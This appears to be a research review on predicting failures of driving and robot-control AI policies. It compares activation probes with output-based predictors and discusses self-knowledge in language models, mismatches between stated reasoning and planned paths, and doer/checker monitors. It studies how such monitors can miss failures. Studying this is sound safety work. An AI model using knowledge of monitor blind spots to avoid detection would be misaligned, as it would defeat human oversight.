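Advani and colleagues applied this kind of test to driving in September 2026. For each of two models, they asked whether errors are more common when activations differ from those produced by the training data, whether a predictor trained on failures can detect them from the activations, and whether adding activations improves a predictor that already uses outputs and vehicle state.

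They fitted every predictor and chose every threshold using only the training data. When they split that data, they kept frames from the same recording together. To compute novelty, they compressed each frame's activations to 128 numbers and fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to those from the training frames. The less probable a new frame's activations were under this mixture, the higher its novelty score.

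They used a bootstrap to judge whether a difference between two predictors was real. Each round draws recordings at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set, then recomputes the difference on that sample. The middle 95% of the results from 2,000 rounds form an interval. If the interval includes zero, the test does not establish which predictor is better. Drawing whole recordings matters because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

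### The map model

The first model, LaneSegNet, turns images from seven cameras into a map of nearby lanes. A planner could use this map, but LaneSegNet is not itself a driving policy. Advani and colleagues matched each predicted lane to a real one and measured the average distance between them. They counted a frame as a failure if this distance, averaged over the frame's matched lanes, exceeded half a metre. The average excluded lanes that the model missed or predicted where none existed.

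For the outputs, they tried two approaches. One gave a network the raw shapes of up to 64 predicted lanes. The other summarised the predictions in 167 numbers, such as the lanes' confidence, length and curvature and how far some of them duplicated each other. On 4,439 test frames, the results were:

| Predictor and its input | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of whole-image features | 0.636 | 0.545 |
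| Novelty of image features around the road | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye-view grid | 0.729 | 0.666 |
| Trained on image and grid activations | 0.780 | 0.761 |
| Trained on raw predicted lanes | 0.809 | 0.787 |
| Trained on the 167-number summary | 0.825 | 0.792 |
| Trained on the summary and activations | 0.811 | 0.782 |

Measuring novelty predicted failures moderately well here, training on failures worked better, and using the outputs worked best, perhaps because a badly drawn lane often looks wrong on its own. It may wobble, vary in width or overlap another lane.

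Adding activations to the summary changed AUROC by −0.014 (interval −0.035 to 0.008). Because training results depend partly on random starting weights, Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison with five different starts. The average change was +0.006 (−0.016 to 0.027). They also trained a third model to combine the scores of the two separate predictors, which changed AUROC by +0.007 (−0.002 to 0.015). Discarding the riskiest fifth of frames by this combined score would leave a failure rate of 32.78% among the rest, compared with 32.86% using the outputs alone.

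A large gain from the activations is unlikely, since every interval ends below 0.03, but these tests don't prove that the activations add nothing.

### The planner

VAD is the more relevant model, because it plans the car's path. Advani and colleagues trained the same kind of small network on its 512 planning activations, the 24-number baseline or both. The table gives AUROC for every failure label:

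| Failure label | Activations | Outputs and state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean path error above 2 m, or a new collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Mean path error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 m after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Passing within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not tested |
| Touching the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

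The activations predict failure well, but in all five cases where Advani and colleagues added them to the outputs and vehicle state, the result was about the same as with the outputs and vehicle state alone. The only increase was 0.003, for heading errors, and it was not statistically significant. Average precision for the same label fell from 0.691 to 0.685.

The differences would also be small in practice. By the broadest label, 31.4% of VAD's plans failed. Discarding the 20% of frames with the highest scores reduced the failure rate among the rest to 20.0% with the activations, 17.1% with the baseline and 17.6% with both.

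Novelty scores failed on this model, with an AUROC on the same label of 0.500 for front-camera features and 0.526 for the bird's-eye-view grid. Left turns and busy junctions are common in the training data, so a familiar frame can still lead to a bad plan. Advani and colleagues did not report a novelty score for the 512 planning activations, which are closer to the decision and might behave differently.

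### Why the baseline is so strong

Each part of the baseline scored lower than the activations, but the parts together scored higher. On the broadest label, the car's motion and route command reached 0.753, and the planned path and command reached 0.815, compared with 0.844 for the activations. Combining the path with the car's motion raised the score to 0.900. The path's lower score fits the data-processing inequality, since VAD computes the path from the activations. A study that had used only the motion or only the path as its baseline would have concluded that the activations were better.

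The combination probably works because it shows whether a plan suits the car's current movement. A path that covers 30 metres in three seconds is ordinary at 36 kilometres per hour but requires hard acceleration from a standstill.

The choice of label also helps the baseline, because a predictor can identify many failures from the car's speed alone. Most of VAD's path errors concern speed rather than direction. After three seconds, 79.2% of plans were more than a metre too far ahead or behind, compared with 31.5% that were more than a metre to one side. Errors in planned speed produce larger position errors when the car is moving faster. If the human drives at 12 metres per second and VAD plans to go 10% faster, its positions are on average 2.1 metres ahead and the frame counts as a failure. At 4 metres per second, the same 10% puts them 0.7 metres ahead, and the frame does not count as a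 failure.

Advani and colleagues tested VAD on nuScenes, a dataset that also gives an advantage to a baseline with vehicle motion. They note that a planner called AD-MLP achieves competitive results on nuScenes using only the car's own motion. The car's motion might be less informative in a dataset with more sudden hazards.

### Labels that do not depend on the human driver's path

Advani and colleagues added two labels that depend on information missing from the planned path, to remove the advantage that the path gives the baseline. The first is how close the car's planned position would come to the actual future positions of vehicles and pedestrians. The second is whether the planned path touched the edge of the road at a moment when the human's path did not.

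The car touched the road boundary in 15.3% of frames. The baseline predicted these cases better than the activations did, even though it has no map. Adding the activations to the baseline lowered its AUROC from 0.818 to 0.802. One possible explanation is that a car is most likely to touch the boundary on a sharp turn, which the baseline can detect from the planned path.

Passing within a metre of another road user occurred in 12.8% of frames and was hard to predict from any of the inputs. At the junction, this label would record a turn too close in front of the van. The 512 activations reached only 0.705, and a more flexible network given VAD's 32 most confident road-user tokens reached 0.697. The activations should help most with this label, because VAD represents the van internally and the baseline contains nothing about it.

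For this label, Advani and colleagues report results only for separate predictors, which they say cannot establish whether two sources complement each other. The baseline may have reached 0.703 by detecting dense, slow traffic, and the activation-based predictor 0.705 by detecting vehicles on a crossing path. If so, combining them could work considerably better than using either alone. The audit's general conclusion is therefore least well supported for collisions with other road users, where a warning matters most.

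The token-only RiskMonitor of Xiong and colleagues is another reason for doubt, since it reached 0.851 on VAD with a similar label. Part of the gap may come from the label's definition, because theirs flagged fewer frames. RiskMonitor's training may also have extracted more from the tokens than the audit's did.

RiskMonitor also improved when given distances calculated from VAD's forecasts for other road users. Those forecasts are outputs, so a black-box predictor could use them if the system exposes them. The audit's 24 numbers don't include them, so a fuller output baseline might also beat 0.703.

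### Recognising turns

The route command alone predicted heading errors well because these errors are much more common in turns than on straight roads. For example, suppose the policy fails on 5% of 900 straight-road frames and 50% of 100 turn frames. A predictor that gives every turn frame the same high score and every straight-road frame the same low score has an AUROC of 0.74, even though it cannot tell which turn frames will fail.

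On strongly curved paths, every predictor of heading errors in the audit was close to chance. Sideways errors followed a milder version of this pattern, rising from 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths to 52.5% on strongly curved ones, where the best predictor's AUROC fell to about 0.70.

If both predictors succeed mainly by recognising turns, the activations can add little, because the route command already identifies a turn. The high scores then show only that activations and outputs both identify the same situations as difficult. Neither was much use for predicting whether a particular left turn would lead to a heading error.

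### Saliency maps and camera images

An earlier experiment appears to favour internal access. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Mohseni and colleagues trained one failure predictor on PilotNet's saliency maps and another on the camera images themselves. Both had PilotNet's architecture and learned to predict the size of its steering error. The table gives the share of errors above 5 degrees that each detected:

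| Steering angle | Saliency maps | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

PilotNet computes the saliency map from the image, so the map cannot contain more information than the image does. The map's advantage on gentle bends comes from making that information easier to use. If PilotNet is responding to a shadow instead of the lane marking, the map shows this directly, whereas a predictor given only the image would have to infer it. PilotNet performed poorly on sharp turns in general, which may be why both predictors caught the same share of errors there.

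The evidence is thin. Mohseni and colleagues had only 54,000 images from one camera and describe their results as preliminary. They made the saliency maps with a deliberately undertrained PilotNet to get enough errors. They also initialized the predictor with PilotNet's image-processing layers, so some of its skill may have come from those layers rather than the maps.

The more serious problem is that they did not report how often the predictor raised false alarms. A predictor that raised an alarm on every frame would detect 100% of errors. In later tests by Grewal and colleagues, ThirdEye, which uses similar maps, caught more failures than the image-based SelfOracle, but a much larger share of its alarms were false.

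Mohseni and colleagues also did not compare the maps with PilotNet's steering angle or the car's motion. Their result is about what activations add to images, so it does not conflict with the audit, which is about what activations add to outputs and vehicle state.

### Detecting failures from a robot's actions

Research on robot manipulation has compared internal and external detectors on more models than driving research has. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) argues that a robot's planned actions are enough to detect failures early. Its detector computes two numbers each time the robot makes a new plan. One is the mean squared difference between the new plan and the previous one over the period both cover, which is large when the robot keeps changing its plan. The other is the overall size of the planned movements, included because large corrections often precede a failure.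 A small recurrent network tracks both numbers over time.

ActProbe is not purely a detector of actions. It also receives the time elapsed and a numerical representation of the task instruction. The comparison with SAFE, whose detectors read the policy's activations, covered five combinations of robot-control model and simulated benchmark. AUROC here uses only the first quarter of each attempt, so it measures early warning better than SAFE's original whole-attempt scores. The last column shows the best result from any detector that used activations, including several variants of SAFE:

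| Model and benchmark | Tasks | ActProbe | Best with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | Seen in training | 0.801 | 0.796 |
| π0, LIBERO | Unseen | 0.714 | 0.628 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Seen in training | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Unseen | 0.738 | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | Seen in training | 0.774 | 0.742 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | Unseen | 0.763 | 0.703 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | Seen in training | 0.700 | 0.749 |
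| π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | Unseen | 0.738 | 0.731 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, long tasks | Seen in training | 0.827 | 0.809 |

ActProbe had the highest score on all four sets of unseen tasks, though its lead for π0.5 was negligible. On seen tasks, activations were clearly better in two of the five cases. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that activations mix the appearance of a scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small probe partly learns what the training tasks look like, which helps on those tasks but hurts on others.

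Action signals also transfer between policies. A version of ActProbe trained on GR00T predicted π0.5's failures without retraining, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.70. A probe on internal activations generally needs new training for each model.

Other results make ActProbe's advantage over SAFE less clear. When the task instruction was removed in the GR00T tests, ActProbe scored below SAFE on two of five task categories, in one case 0.628 against 0.774. On a real robot, ActProbe classified 11 of 24 attempts correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE, but the better of two fixed strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right at least 12 times. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested ActProbe with their own measure of early warning, it scored below SAFE on unseen tasks. The ranking evidently depends on the tasks, the training data and the scoring method.

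In one of the paper's side experiments, adding the position and velocity of the robot's hand to ActProbe lowered its AUROC on unseen tasks from 0.730 to 0.626 for OpenVLA and from 0.733 to 0.689 for GR00T. Position probably does affect whether a robot fails, but the detector probably learned which positions were dangerous in the training tasks, and these did not carry over. In the driving audit, extra inputs may likewise fail to help VAD's baseline because of what it learns from them, even if they contain useful information.

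### When activations did add something

*ActProbe* compares separate detectors, so it does not measure how much activations add to other signals. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) come closer in *VLA-Scope*. They ran OpenVLA on ten tasks while changing the background, camera angle, instruction wording, lighting, image noise, object layout or the robot's starting position. Of 1,400 attempts, 649 failed. Their predictor uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and they always tested it on a task left out of its training.

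The predictor had an AUROC of 0.791 after 60 actions when it used a description of the robot's actions so far and the inferred type of change. Adding OpenVLA's activations raised the AUROC to 0.850. The predictor also outperformed versions of ActProbe and SAFE that Zhu and colleagues retrained on the same attempts.

This gain is much larger than the driving audit's intervals for LaneSegNet would allow. How Zhu and colleagues prepared the activations may explain part of it. They averaged the activations over the attempt, starting at the tenth action, and compressed 4,096 numbers to 32 so that the activations could not overwhelm the 14 numbers describing the actions. Advani and colleagues added 512 activations from a single moment to a baseline of 24 numbers.

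The two models also differ in their outputs. VAD outputs a plan for the next three seconds, which gives a good deal of information about its upcoming behavior. OpenVLA outputs only its next action, so more of that information may be available only in its activations. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately gave the robot unfamiliar inputs, whereas nuScenes contains ordinary driving.

Their baseline had no camera images or measurements of the robot's position, which leaves open whether an outside predictor could have matched the gain. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) suggests that images would help. Its monitor for robot-control models performed worst with only the robot's state and actions, and was best at detecting risk when it combined them with camera images over time. Kuhn likewise found that the camera was the best single source in driving. A full comparison therefore needs a baseline with images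 as well as one without.

### How far the audit reaches

Supporters of probes can reply that the audit covers only one driving policy, since LaneSegNet draws maps, and that it is open-loop, so it contains no cases where one poor decision leads to another. If the car crept too far into a junction and met an unfamiliar view, the policy's activations might reveal the problem while the planned path still looked reasonable. Advani and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

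Another reply is that their predictors were too small to find what the activations contain. They tried adding the activations directly and training a model on them to correct the baseline's errors, and neither gave a clear improvement. A larger network might find more, but it could also get more from the camera images, and a probe is attractive in practice mainly because it is small and needs little compute. If a probe needs a large network and a large collection of failures, a separate predictor becomes a more reasonable alternative.

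The closed-loop evidence for activations comes from Liang and colleagues, who trained a probe on failures but did not train a baseline on the same failures using outputs and vehicle state. Their comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of reading activations from the benefit of learning from failures.

For VAD, the fixed temporal-consistency score had an AUROC only 0.043 below the probe's, and a trained baseline could plausibly close that gap. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, the probe flagged 55.9% of the frames before a failure, while temporal consistency flagged 28.0%. To match the probe at that rate, a trained baseline would have to flag about twice as many of these frames as temporal consistency did.

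No evidence so far shows that activations help predict VAD's agreement with human drivers on nuScenes when a developer already has the planned path and the car's motion. Nobody has made the comparison needed to tell whether activations help predict collisions in closed-loop driving.

### An experiment that would decide it

The necessary parts already exist. Liang and colleagues have closed-loop drives of three policies, with activations recorded at every step and failures labelled by type. Advani and colleagues have a suitable baseline and a method for testing what activations add to it. A combined experiment would train four predictors on the same drives:

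| Predictor | Planned path, motion and command | Activations | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The baseline should include the last few seconds of plans and vehicle motion, because Kuhn's results improved when the predictor had access to plans over time. If a policy also outputs forecasts for other road users, the baseline should include them. All four predictors would be trained on the same failures and tuned with equal effort.

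To tell whether the activations lack useful information or the predictor fails to learn from it, the experimenters could train another copy of predictor 2 on activations from other frames chosen at random. These shuffled activations would add the same number of inputs but no information about the current scene. If real activations did no better than shuffled ones, they would not be useful at that amount of data. If shuffled activations lowered the score and real ones left it unchanged, the real ones would contain useful information, but the extra inputs would be cancelling out its benefit. Repeating the training with a quarter, half and all of the drives would show whether more data was likely to reveal a gain.

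The experimenters should compare the predictors within each type of manoeuvre, so that a predictor can't score well just by recognising a left turn. They should also report how many failures each predictor warns of at the same rate of false alarms, and bootstrap over whole routes to estimate the uncertainty. They could need many routes. The LaneSegNet interval extended about 0.02 on either side of its centre, and halving its width would take roughly four times as many independent recordings.

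If predictor 2 beat predictor 1, the activations would add information to outputs and vehicle state. If predictor 4 then did no better than predictor 3, a second perception system could get the same information from the camera images. The activations could still be worth using, because a probe needs far less computation than a second perception system. For a deterministic policy, a gain of predictor 4 over predictor 3 would be more surprising, because it would mean the policy had extracted something from its inputs that a separate network trained on the same failures could not.

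## Whether the signal is self-knowledge or scene difficulty

If a probe on VAD's activations predicted failures better than the planned path and the car's motion together, the activations might represent something about VAD's own limits, such as a poor estimate of the van's speed. They might also just represent the junction in more detail, which could also help predict failures because turning left across traffic is hard for every policy.

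Whether the probe detects hard scenes or one policy's limits affects how it can be used. If it detects hard scenes, one predictor could serve every policy in a fleet and keep working after a software update; otherwise, each policy needs its own probe. The distinction also affects what the car should do when the probe predicts a failure. Handing control to a backup policy helps if only the main policy is about to fail, but not if the scene is too hard for both.

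### What counts as privileged access

A person usually knows she is hungry without studying her own behaviour, whereas other people have to infer it from what she says and does. Philosophers call this privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalent for AI models, in which a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but this isn't introspection, because anyone else who looks at the thermometer can do the same.

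Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition for privileged access in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. The model's internal states must encode the information, and an observer with only the model's inputs and outputs must be unable to recover it reliably. By this standard, Advani and colleagues' audit gives no evidence of privileged access in VAD, because the planned path and the car's motion predicted most kinds of error at least as well as the activations did.

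For failure prediction, the outside predictor also has to be as capable as the policy. A probe on VAD's activations might beat a network trained from scratch on camera images simply because VAD has already learned to represent traffic, which wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge. Another driving policy of similar quality is a fairer comparison. The test is to train one probe on policy A's activations and another on policy B's activations from the same scenes, with both predicting A's failures. If A has privileged access, the probe on A's activations should do better.

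The probe on B's activations can still learn a lot about A, because it trains on A's failures. If A is unusually bad at roundabouts and B's activations represent roundabouts, this probe will learn to score roundabouts highly. A predictor can therefore be specific to one policy without privileged access to it, as Kuhn's predictors were for BMW's system.

### Two policies and 100 scenes

Suppose policies A and B each fail on 20 of 100 scenes, and 16 of those scenes are the same. The table shows how many scenes of each kind three different probes flag when they try to predict A's failures:

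| Scenes | Number | Probe on B's activations | Probe on A that detects hard scenes | Probe on A that detects A's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies fail | 16 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Only A fails | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Only B fails | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither fails | 76 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| AUROC, all scenes | | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AUROC, scenes where A and B differ | | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each of the three probes catches 16 of A's 20 failures and raises 4 false alarms, so they all have the same AUROC over the 100 scenes. But the first probe only detects B's failures, and it scores well because B usually fails where A does. We can tell which probe contains information specific to A only from the eight scenes where one policy fails and the other doesn't.

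In those eight scenes, every failure of B is a success for A, so a probe that follows B's failures will score far below chance. The probe that detects hard scenes therefore beats it by 0.5 without containing any self-knowledge. A probe on A's activations supports privileged access only if it beats both chance and the outside probe on these scenes.

Both probes should also train on all the scenes, not just the disagreements. In a training set of disagreements, B fails exactly when A succeeds, so a probe on B's activations could predict whether A fails by predicting whether B fails and reversing the answer.

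### Whether language models represent their coming errors

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test on language models. It bears directly on failure prediction because the probes predict whether the model's answer will be right. The researchers used three models of similar size (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Their probes read the activations at the end of each question, before the model answered. The outside probes read activations from the other two models, or from an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search.

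Across all the questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its errors better than another model's activations did. On mathematics, even the embedding model's activations did as well as the model's own. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison obscured a difference, because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. They therefore trained the probes on all the questions but compared them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

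On these disagreements, the model's own activations predicted its factual errors better in all nine combinations of model and question set. Mathematics showed no such advantage. In a follow-up, they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a model to predict and as an outsider. The table shows how much the AUROC of a model's own probe exceeded that of the best outside language model on disagreements, averaged over layers. The first three question sets are factual and MATH is mathematical:

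| Model being predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The advantages were small. All were statistically significant on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on Mintaka only Llama's was. Ashuach and colleagues report each advantage as a share of the distance to a perfect score, from which the scores can be calculated. For the three smaller models, the AUROC of a model's own probe was roughly 0.74 to 0.80 over all factual questions but only 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements. Part of the drop may reflect the difficulty of the questions, since models tend to disagree on borderline ones. Even so, most of what the probes detected was probably difficulty that the models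 shared. Some of the measured advantage may arise because outside probes are pulled below chance, as in the example of A and B.

Ashuach and colleagues found further evidence for this when they replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns. A probe on the model's own activations kept 54% to 75% of its above-chance performance. An unfamiliar name is a warning sign even without the rest of the question, much as a left-turn command is before the van comes into view.

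The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether a particular model retrieves a particular fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem lies more in its structure, which every model can represent. An ordinary left turn seems closer to the mathematics case, because its difficulty comes from distances, speeds and road layout. Trams may be closer to the factual case for a policy that saw few of them in training, since another policy trained on different drives might handle them well. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to look for self-knowledge in scenes with rare objects and signs before busy junctions.

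### Predicting settings and behaviour

Other language-model experiments concern what a model will do or how it is configured, not whether it will be right. A driving policy could contain perfect information about its planned left turn but none about whether the turn will end in a collision. These experiments are therefore indirect evidence about failure prediction, though they show how easily shared information can be mistaken for self-knowledge.

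Song and colleagues tested whether language models can report their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. Comşa and Shanahan had earlier asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models, but asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, almost regardless of the real setting.

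They then asked the models to judge the temperature setting used to generate sentences, both their own and other models'. Accuracy was no better than chance, and a model judged its own temperature no more accurately than other models did. But the test may have been too hard. A language model's network computes a score for each possible next word, and a separate step then uses the temperature to pick one. The network may therefore have no direct information about the temperature, whereas its activations could contain signs of a coming error.

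Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found evidence for self-knowledge of behaviour. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. They measure the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

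(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the model's own explanations removed more errors (30.2% to 35.9%) than the replacements did (28.0% to 33.2%). The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. But in every family, the replacements still removed at least 88% as many errors as the model's own explanations.

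In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no advantage on a different task. They looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and edited the prompts to test what caused it. For example, Gemma wrongly described the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They turned thousands of these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour.

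They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer these questions about themselves and about each other, using 23,944 examples for each version. On more than 1,300 new questions about each model, neither model answered questions about itself better than the other model trained on the same data. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did about as well as the trained models just by reading the conversation.

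The two findings may be compatible, because the outsiders had different information. The replacement explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study came from models that had no record of the first model's behaviour, whereas Karvonen and colleagues gave the outsider thousands of examples. A model's small advantage over an outsider might therefore disappear once the outsider has studied enough of the model's history. This matters for driving because a fleet operator has this kind of record.

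The evidence is not settled, however. Karvonen and colleagues note that Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, in which the edit always removed a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that models need more training data to show it on a broader task.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading the activations of another model, Gemma-3-27B. Its AUROC was 0.814 with the conversation alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with a tool. As in the driving audit, access to activations did not help a predictor that already had good outside information. Here, too, Claude was predicting behaviour rather than errors.

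### Swapping activations between driving policies

Each of Liang and colleagues' probes used activations and failures from the same policy, so their results cannot show whether the signal is self-knowledge or scene difficulty. ActProbe partly worked when moved between robot-control models, which suggests that different models share some warning signs, although it uses planned actions rather than activations.

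The full test could use the three policies that Liang and colleagues ran on the same Bench2Drive routes. The experimenters would need to record the camera images, vehicle state and route commands from VAD's drives, then run UniAD on those recordings to get its activations for the same moments that VAD faced. They couldn't just compare activations from each policy's own drives, because in closed loop the policies end up in different positions and see different views.

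Researchers could train one probe on VAD's activations and another on UniAD's, both to predict VAD's failures. Repeating this for every combination of the three policies would give three probes that use the failing policy's own activations and six that use another policy's. The other policy should be about as capable as the one whose failures are being predicted. UniAD and VAD seem well matched, since probes on the two performed almost equally well in Liang and colleagues' tests. However, UniAD might represent scenes less well from positions it would not have driven into itself.

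Both probes should also receive VAD's planned path and the car's motion. VAD's activations determine its plan, while UniAD's reflect a different one, so without this step VAD's probe could do better just because it has information about where VAD is going, which any outsider could get from VAD's output. A network trained only to recognise images could serve as another outsider, like the embedding model, to show how much of the signal requires any knowledge of driving.

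The most informative routes would be those that only one of the two policies completes safely. Some differences in outcome would be due to chance, since the simulated traffic can vary between runs. If two identical policies each failed on a route half the time, their outcomes would differ in half of all single-run comparisons. The experimenters would therefore have to run both policies on each route several times and look for reliable differences in failure rates.

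They would also need more routes than a normal test. If two policies disagreed on a fifth of routes, as the language models did on factual questions, Liang and colleagues' 44 test routes would contain about nine disagreements, and their 220 additional routes would contain about 44 more. Ashuach and colleagues had between 805 and 2,320 disagreements for each pair of models on each factual question set, and they found AUROC differences of only 0.02 or 0.03. A driving test with about 53 disagreements could detect a large amount of self-knowledge but would probably miss a small one.

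If VAD's activations still had a clear advantage, the probe would be detecting something about VAD that an equally capable policy could not infer from the scene and the plan. If UniAD's activations did just as well, a fleet operator could use one good scene model for every policy and train only a small readout on each policy's failures.

### Whether stated reasoning matches the planned path

Some driving models generate text that explains their reasoning before they output a path, for example that they will slow down because a pedestrian is crossing. This text may not describe what the model is about to do, even though it looks like the most direct form of self-knowledge.

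Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, checked whether paths ended on the side that the reasoning had stated, left or right. They also edited the reasoning to see whether the path would change. One edit rewrote the decision, such as turning a nudge to the right into a nudge to the left, and another deleted the text. The last two columns show how far each edit moved the path beyond the effect of a harmless rewording, as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras:

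| Model and test set | Path ends on stated side | Decision rewritten | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 8% | 19% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 19% | Under 1% |

AutoVLA's paths usually matched its stated direction, but rewriting the decision changed them less than deleting the text did. Its reasoning and path probably agree mainly because both depend on the same images and route instruction. For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted where the path ended no better than chance, even though rewriting the decision changed their paths more than it changed AutoVLA's.

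The Alpamayo results may exaggerate the mismatch, because a car can move left within its lane while the road curves right. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 stated that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

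Yu and colleagues took such context into account when they labelled 150 pairs of reasoning and path from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. They judged the reasoning reliable in 100 pairs, meaning that it was accurate about the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense. In 26 of those 100, the path was inconsistent with the reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much the reasoning affects the path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly identical paths whether the reasoning called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration, as long as the model had camera images or the car's recent motion. Manalu and colleagues measured a moderate effect in the same model. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that removing the reasoning changed driving performance only slightly in several models. It also found that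 the Alpamayo models' paths were better than their stated actions, so a mismatch between the two does not always mean the path is wrong.

A mismatch between the reasoning and the path can still be a useful warning. Among Yu and colleagues' reliable cases, 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. Part of this difference follows from their definition of reliable reasoning, which always proposes a safe manoeuvre, so a path that carries it out will usually be safe too.

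They also built an automatic monitor in which a language model compares the reasoning with the path, using the path's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. SelfOracle caught at most 3 of the 9. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the monitor caught 7.

This monitor does not depend on self-knowledge. It compares two outputs of the same model, much as temporal consistency compares successive plans, so an observer without access to the activations can run it. It can't detect an error that affects both outputs. If Alpamayo misses the van, and its reasoning states that the way is clear while its path turns left, the two outputs agree. Before the monitor was tested, Yu and colleagues' annotators removed cases like this, where the reasoning was wrong about the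 scene. These made up 43 of the 50 unreliable cases, and a car on the road would have no annotator to remove them.

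## Whether the predictor misses the same failures as the policy

A monitor that compares a driving model's reasoning with its path gives no warning when both leave out the van. A probe may have a similar weakness. Suppose the pedestrian near the side-road crossing is standing in low sun, and VAD's activations don't represent her. VAD plans a turn across the crossing, and the probe gives a low score because the activations it reads contain no information about her. The main safety argument for a separate predictor is that a probe may miss what the policy misses.

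### The doer and the checker

Safety engineers often split driving between a doer, which drives the car, and a checker, which only tests whether the doer's next action is safe and intervenes if it isn't. Xiong and colleagues trace the idea behind RiskMonitor to a version of this design that Koopman and Wagner proposed in 2016.

A checker can be much simpler than the policy it checks. Finding a good path through a junction means weighing many options, but checking that one path stays clear of a van mostly requires the van's position and speed. Engineers can also verify a small checker far more thoroughly than a large network. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, uses this idea in certified control, an architecture in which a small certifier checks what the main controller proposes.

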